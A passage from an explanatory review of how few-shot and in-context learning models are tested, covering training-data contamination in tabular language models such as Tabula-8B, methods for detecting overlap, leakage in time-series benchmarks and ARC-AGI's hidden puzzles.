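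After correcting for this, Bendou and colleagues got better predictions than cross-validation when they had 10 or fewer examples per class. On tieredImageNet, their method did as well with 10 examples per class as cross-validation did with 17. The predictions are least reliable when the classes overlap, which is when a user most needs a warning.

Wang and colleagues trained small models to flag queries that a language model would likely get wrong. The small models flagged 2.2% of queries, and 88% of those were queries that the language model got wrong with almost any examples. But such queries made up about 17% of the total on average, so the small models caught only around one in nine of them. Training them also takes many labelled queries from the same task, which a few-shot user doesn't have.

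Users who only want to know which method to use may not need an exact estimate. Shimabucoro and colleagues ranked five methods in each episode by estimated accuracy and compared the result with the true ranking. The rank correlation was at most about 0.4. On miniImageNet, choosing the best method for each episode would have given 71.4% accuracy, but choosing by the estimates gave at most 64.3%. Always using prototypical networks, which had the highest average, gave 66.1%. Always using the method with the highest average also beat choosing by the estimates on Meta-Album, a collection of images from many fields, but lost by about one point on CIFAR-FS.

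## How can models trained on vast or undisclosed data be tested on new tasks?

Testers can guarantee a disjoint split only if they know what the training data contain. Snell and colleagues could list their 64 training classes and check that these included none of the 20 test classes. Tabula-8B, a 2024 language model for tables, trained on about four million tables from the web and the code-sharing site GitHub, too many for anyone to read. Many companies don't disclose what their language models trained on, so outsiders have no list to check a test against. In both cases the test data may already be in the training data, perhaps under another name, a problem known as *contamination*.

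Tables are useful for studying this problem because researchers often use the same public tables for both training and testing. A task here is to predict one column of a table, and the support set consists of complete rows.

### Tabula-8B on 165 tables

The developers of Tabula-8B built it by further training Llama 3 8B, an ordinary language model, on tables written out as text. They reported that, with a few labelled rows, it beat standard methods by 5 to 15 percentage points. They acknowledged that up to a third of their test tables might also be in the training data, but expected this to matter little.

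The developers of Tabula-8B had published the model, its training data and their tests, so others could check their results. Gorla and Puduppully (2026), in *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, gave the model four labelled rows from each of 165 tables and compared its accuracy with that of always guessing the most common class. In a quartile task, the model must classify a number, such as a price, as being in the lowest, second, third or highest quarter of the values.

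| Kind of task | Tables | Median gain over the commonest class, in points | Tables with no gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes | 64 | 2.5 | 30 |
| Several classes | 55 | −0.3 | 30 |
| Quartiles | 46 | 32.6 | 5 |

The model's average accuracy of 63.4% did not reflect these differences. On a table about strokes, the model got 94.9% right, the same as if it had always chosen the most common answer.

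The comparison is harder on some tasks than on others. Quartiles are about equally common, so guessing gets roughly 25% and leaves 75 points to gain, while the stroke table leaves only five. The guessing rule also knows which class is commonest in the test set, which four rows can't reliably show. A model can therefore pick up something useful without beating the rule. Cohen's kappa measures this better:

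$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of correct answers and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often the model gives each answer and how often each is true. On a table of space missions, Tabula-8B did only 0.1 points better than always guessing the most common class, but its kappa was 0.24, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect. The small gains therefore don't prove that the model learned nothing.

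### Three kinds of leakage

Gorla and Puduppully then searched the training data for rows from the ten tables on which Tabula-8B scored highest. Eight of the ten showed some form of contamination.

The clearest case was a table about women's employment, on which the model scored 99.6%. The training data contained all 753 of the table's rows, including their labels, under slightly different column names.

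In other cases, individual records were scattered across several training tables. For five tables of share and Bitcoin prices, the model had to predict the quartile of a day's closing price, and copies of the records in the training data included the closing price itself. Tabula-8B also named the correct type of Pokémon characters 99.0% of the time. A comparison model got 98 characters wrong, and a search of the training data found all 98 with their correct type.

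A search for copied rows would miss the third kind. One table lists workouts on Peloton exercise bikes, and the task is to predict the day of the week from columns that include the date. None of the workouts appeared in the training data. But a search for one of the dates, 30 November 2021, together with "Tuesday" found 844 matches in unrelated tables, such as a record of transit delays in Toronto, so the model could have remembered which day of the week it was.

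Whether the Peloton case counts as contamination is debatable. Somebody who wants the weekdays filled in has no reason to object to a model that knows them. The 99.4% result is misleading only as evidence that the model learned a rule from four rows. The search also shows only that the model could have recalled the answer. It might have calculated the day instead.

A larger limitation is that the search covered only the tables where the model scored highest, so it can't show whether contamination was rarer where the model did badly.

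### What a model without tables can do

To find out what the training on tables had added, Gorla and Puduppully trained the same Llama model on 50,000 general instructions that included no tables. These are the results for the 119 tables with two or more classes, leaving out the quartile tasks:

| Model | Accuracy | Mean gain over the commonest class |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B without further training | 47.7 | −9.4 |
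| Llama 3 8B trained on general instructions | 58.6 | 1.6 |
| Tabula-8B | 63.5 | 6.5 |

The control model reached 92.2% of Tabula-8B's accuracy, which Gorla and Puduppully take as a sign that following instructions matters more than knowledge of tables. But always guessing the most common class gets about 57% right, which is already 90% of Tabula-8B's accuracy. The control model's gain over this baseline was a quarter of Tabula-8B's.

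Training on tables thus added about five points. Contamination explains some of this gain but apparently not most of it. When the researchers left out five contaminated tables, tables' share of the improvement over plain Llama fell only from 31% to 27%.

Contamination may matter more on the quartile tasks, where the control model gained 5.6 points over guessing and Tabula-8B 34.0. The researchers trained a second control model on 10,000 additional quartile examples from 20 tables, then tested it on the other 26. It gained 25.8 points, so most of Tabula-8B's lead came from familiarity with this kind of question. The rest of the lead came entirely from financial tables:

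| Quartile tasks | Tables | Tabula-8B's gain | Second control model's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices and other financial data | 12 | 66.1 | 48.2 |
| Everything else | 14 | 6.5 | 6.7 |

The second control model did see tables, and these probably included share prices, since the researchers chose the 20 tables at random. Its gain of 48 points shows how easy these tasks are. The inputs include the day's opening, highest and lowest prices, which make the closing price easy to estimate closely. Tabula-8B's further 18 points may come from memorized prices or just from more practice with such tables.

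### Training on invented tables

Developers can rule out direct overlap between training and test data by training only on synthetic tables, for which a program invents the columns and the relationships between them. TabPFN-v2, for example, was trained on 130 million such datasets, according to *TabSTAR* (Arazi, Shapira and Reichart, 2025).

*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals et al., 2026) compared 33 methods for predicting which borrowers would default, using 14 tables. The three most accurate, TabPFN-3, TabICLv2 and TabPFN-2.5, were trained only on synthetic tables. They can't have stored anything about real borrowers, so they must have learned about each group of borrowers from the rows in their input. This is some of the best evidence that in-context learners learn from the tables they are given.

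Benchmarks can still influence such a model indirectly. If developers try many ways of generating tables and keep the one that does best on public benchmarks, they have fitted the model to those benchmarks without training it on any of their rows. Baesens and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and their data allow a partial check. Seven of their tables, including those from a second set of tasks about the size of losses, were proprietary, so developers are unlikely to have tuned models on them. TabPFN-3 beat CatBoost, the strongest conventional method, on six of the seven.

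Synthetic tables don't teach a model what real columns mean. FlexTab, a model trained on about 300,000 real tables, uses column names and text as well as numbers. Polewczyk, Schambach and colleagues (2026) report in *FlexTab* that it reached 77.3% accuracy on a benchmark with many text columns, compared with 70.7% for TabPFNv2.6, which was trained on synthetic data. On the mostly numerical TabArena, TabPFNv2.6 scored 88.7% and FlexTab 87.1%. Knowledge of real tables is useful, so developers will keep training on them, and testers will have to look for overlap between training and test tables.

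### How to search for overlap

Comparing every test row with every training row as text would be slow and would miss copies with reordered columns. Polewczyk and colleagues instead gave each row a numerical fingerprint. A function $h$ turns the text of each cell into a 64-bit number, and the fingerprint of row $r$ is the sum over its cells:

$$F(r) = \sum_j h(r_j) \bmod 2^{64}$$

The sum doesn't depend on the order of the columns, and two different rows almost never share a fingerprint. The researchers counted a test table as leaked if at least 10% of its rows matched a single training table. By this measure, 8 of their 158 test tables were leaked.

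The method misses any copy that differs slightly. If one version of a table has "3" where the other has "3.0", the fingerprints don't match, and dropping a column changes every fingerprint in the table.

The researchers then searched again with a network that summarises each table as a list of numbers and compares two lists to estimate how much the tables overlap. This produced many false matches because large numerical tables share values by coincidence. The researchers had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, judge the three closest matches for each test table, then manually checked the ones it accepted. This raised the number of test tables with training copies from 8 to 25. The true number may be higher, because they didn't check the matches the model rejected. For two of the 25, the training copies lacked the column to be predicted.

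Overlap didn't visibly raise the scores. FlexTab's median score was 0.2 points behind TabPFNv2.6's on numerical tables without known overlap, and 0.3 points behind on those with known overlap. Baesens and colleagues found something similar for TabDPT and Real-TabPFN, which were trained on real tables. The models' developers had removed overlaps only with their own test tables, and three of the credit tables that Baesens and colleagues used were still in the training data. One of these appeared under a generic name and included only 16,714 of its 150,000 rows. Neither model did noticeably better on these three tables than on the others, though three tables are too few to rule out an effect.

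Polewczyk and colleagues suggest that such models gain little because training uses each table only a few times, with a randomly chosen column as the target. A tester who finds overlap can therefore no longer be sure the task was new, but doesn't yet know whether the score is too high.

### Asking the model instead

If the training data are secret, testers can only query the model. In *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025) gave language models multiple-choice questions about eight well-known public tables. Some questions hid about a fifth of the columns in a row and offered five possible sets of values for them. Others asked which of five rows was genuine.

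Multiple-choice questions are a more sensitive test for contamination than asking a model to recite rows from memory. On Adult, a census table, no model answered any of the recitation tests correctly, but all six models in the researchers' final summary did better than chance on the multiple-choice questions. The researchers found signs of contamination for four of the eight tables, mostly in the larger models, and none for a table they had invented.

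But a model can beat chance on these questions without having seen the table. Anyone who knows that first-class tickets cost more can make a good guess at a missing fare on the *Titanic*. The researchers also tried versions with swapped values or with codes instead of names, and accuracy on the *Titanic* table fell substantially. The drop is consistent with memory of the table, but such changes also make general knowledge useless. Silvestri and colleagues stress that their method can never show that a table was absent from training.

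Capano and Böhler used a test called ICLMEM to check whether a table model had stored labels. They gave the model uninformative support sets, so that it had to rely on its weights, and compared it with the same model before the extra training. This comparison is meant to exclude the effect of general knowledge. For each row, they averaged over 48 variations of the support set, such as ones with distracting rows added. They found a moderate signal of memorisation on 8 of 10 tables after training designed to provoke it, but the signal almost disappeared under realistic training.

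An average over all rows can hide a few that the model remembers well. For a table of beer ratings, one threshold flagged 49% of the training rows while wrongly flagging 10% of unused rows. But Capano and Böhler used a lenient criterion for a signal and ran 1,128 tests, so some of the weaker signals may be due to chance. ICLMEM also requires a copy of the model from before the training in question, which outsiders rarely have for a commercial model.

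### Time series that leak into each other

Models that forecast time series, such as electricity demand or share prices, have the same problem. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, traced how the developers of 22 models had used 401 datasets. Only 6% of the datasets had never been used to train any of the models. Overlaps are hard to spot from dataset names. One electricity dataset goes by three names, and two collections contain car-ride data from the same source, but one has Uber rides and the other has Lyft rides.

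The reported effects are large, but some figures need correcting. Meyer and colleagues report that in one benchmark, models that had trained on the test data had errors 47% to 184% lower than the best of the others. An error cannot fall by more than 100%, so they probably mean that the other models' errors were 47% to 184% higher, which would make the reduction 32% to 65%. On datasets without leakage, the best of these models led by at most 14%.

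Meyer and colleagues also summarise an experiment that compared two versions of a forecasting model called Moirai, one trained on 0.1% of the test data and the other on none. The version with this leakage had a lower average percentage error, by 4 points for the small model, 13 for the medium one and 34 for the large one. But the two versions also differed in the rest of their training data, and six pairs of values in the underlying table appear under two different datasets, which looks like a copying mistake. Individual results also vary a lot. For medium-range forecasts of road traffic in Seattle, the large model's error was 33% with leakage and 85% without, but on a taxi dataset the error was higher with leakage, at 71% compared with 60%.

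Information about a time series can leak into the training data even if no part of the series is included, because events such as a pandemic affect many series at once. In an experiment with public transport in Madrid, researchers kept all metro data out of training. The average error in forecasting metro passengers was 439 when the training data for buses, trains and roads stopped before the test period, and 248 when those data continued through it.

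Almost all the training series in that experiment were closely related to the metro. Meyer and colleagues also tested a case where a much smaller share was related, the stock market crash of early 2020. They trained small transformers on 484 series, including seven stock indices such as Germany's DAX and the American Dow Jones, and had them forecast another American index, the S&P 500. For some models the seven indices ended in December 2019, and for others they continued through 2020. Up to 1 May, the average error was 217 without the 2020 data and 190 with them. After that, both groups did equally well. Over ten training runs per condition, the 95% interval for the difference is about 8 to 45, so the effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain and it comes from a single crash.

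### Tests that could not have been in training

Meyer and colleagues conclude that testers should use new test data instead of trying to restrict training data. The test data must also begin after the training data of every model in the comparison ends, which prevents leakage through related series as well as through copies of the test series. The M6 forecasting competition did this by asking for predictions of future asset prices.

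With this method, testers have to wait for new data. Each newer model also needs a later starting date, so its score can't be compared with older models' scores unless testers rerun those models on the newer data. A recent publication date isn't enough for tables, since a new table may contain old records.

Developers who control their own training can reserve test tasks without waiting. Arazi and colleagues trained five versions of TabSTAR, a model for tables with text. They trained each version on 350 tables plus 40 of the 50 benchmark tables and tested it on the other ten, so each benchmark table was held out from one version. This requires five training runs, and it doesn't control for the text that TabSTAR's ready-made language model had already been trained on.

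Testers can also generate tasks by computer, as Raventós and colleagues did with their random regression problems. They can make as many as they need, and each task is extremely unlikely to have been in the training data. But developers may train on the same generator, in which case the test measures only how well a model handles that one family of tasks. Generated tasks may also lack whatever makes real ones difficult.

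An easier option is to disguise existing tasks, for instance by renaming columns or changing values. Gorla and Puduppully cite an earlier experiment in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lost six points of accuracy on familiar tables altered this way. Like flipping labels, disguising a task can also remove knowledge that a model could legitimately use, so a lower score doesn't prove that the model had memorised the table.

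### ARC-AGI's hidden puzzles

ARC-AGI, a series of tests devised by the researcher François Chollet, uses newly written tasks that the organisers keep secret. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, with one grid in each pair from before a change and the other from after it. The system has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to another grid, so the pairs are a support set.

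The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what the actions do and what the goal is by trial and error. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that people can solve all the games.

AI systems have improved quickly on both versions. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 in this year's competition, announced on 4 December, was 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year earlier. The table shows this result alongside recent scores on ARC-AGI-3.

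| Test | System | Conditions | Score, in percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Yi-Chia Chen's system, December 2026 | competition, offline | 91.25 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Tufa Labs' system, December 2026 | competition, offline | 72.56 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | keeps only its own notes | 62.7 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | keeps its earlier reasoning | 99.9 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026 | keeps its earlier reasoning | 100 |

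The competition protects the secrecy of its hidden tasks better, because entries run without internet access and the tasks never leave the organisers' control. But GPT-6 Astra runs on its developer's computers, which receive every game during the test. ARC Prize calls the games it uses for such models "semi-private".

The two scores for GPT-6 Astra in September come from the same games. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other set-up also preserves its reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A system can't build on what it worked out a few moves ago if the testers' software has deleted it, so even on a secret test, a low score may reflect the software's limits on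 memory rather than an inability to learn.

Recalled answers are of little use in the games, and some systems keep a record of what they learn. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that tries a few actions at a time and writes the rules it has confirmed or ruled out into files. No weights changed in response to the test games. Earlier general training still helps such systems, and for each test, one of the selected entries used weights already trained with reinforcement learning. Keeping the test tasks secret prevents a developer from storing them, but the developer can still train on similar public tasks.

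Hidden tests also become less reliable with repeated use, because developers see their scores and keep the changes that raised them. Frieder's best entry scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, higher than the winning score of 72.56%. Kaggle, the platform that hosts the competition, normally uses only part of the hidden tasks for the public leaderboard and the rest for the final ranking, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. The final ranking is better evidence, since nobody could pick an entry by its score on those tasks.

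The best models now score at or near 100% on the current games, so accuracy no longer distinguishes them. ARC Prize also counts how many actions a player needs, which measures how quickly the player learns. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels.
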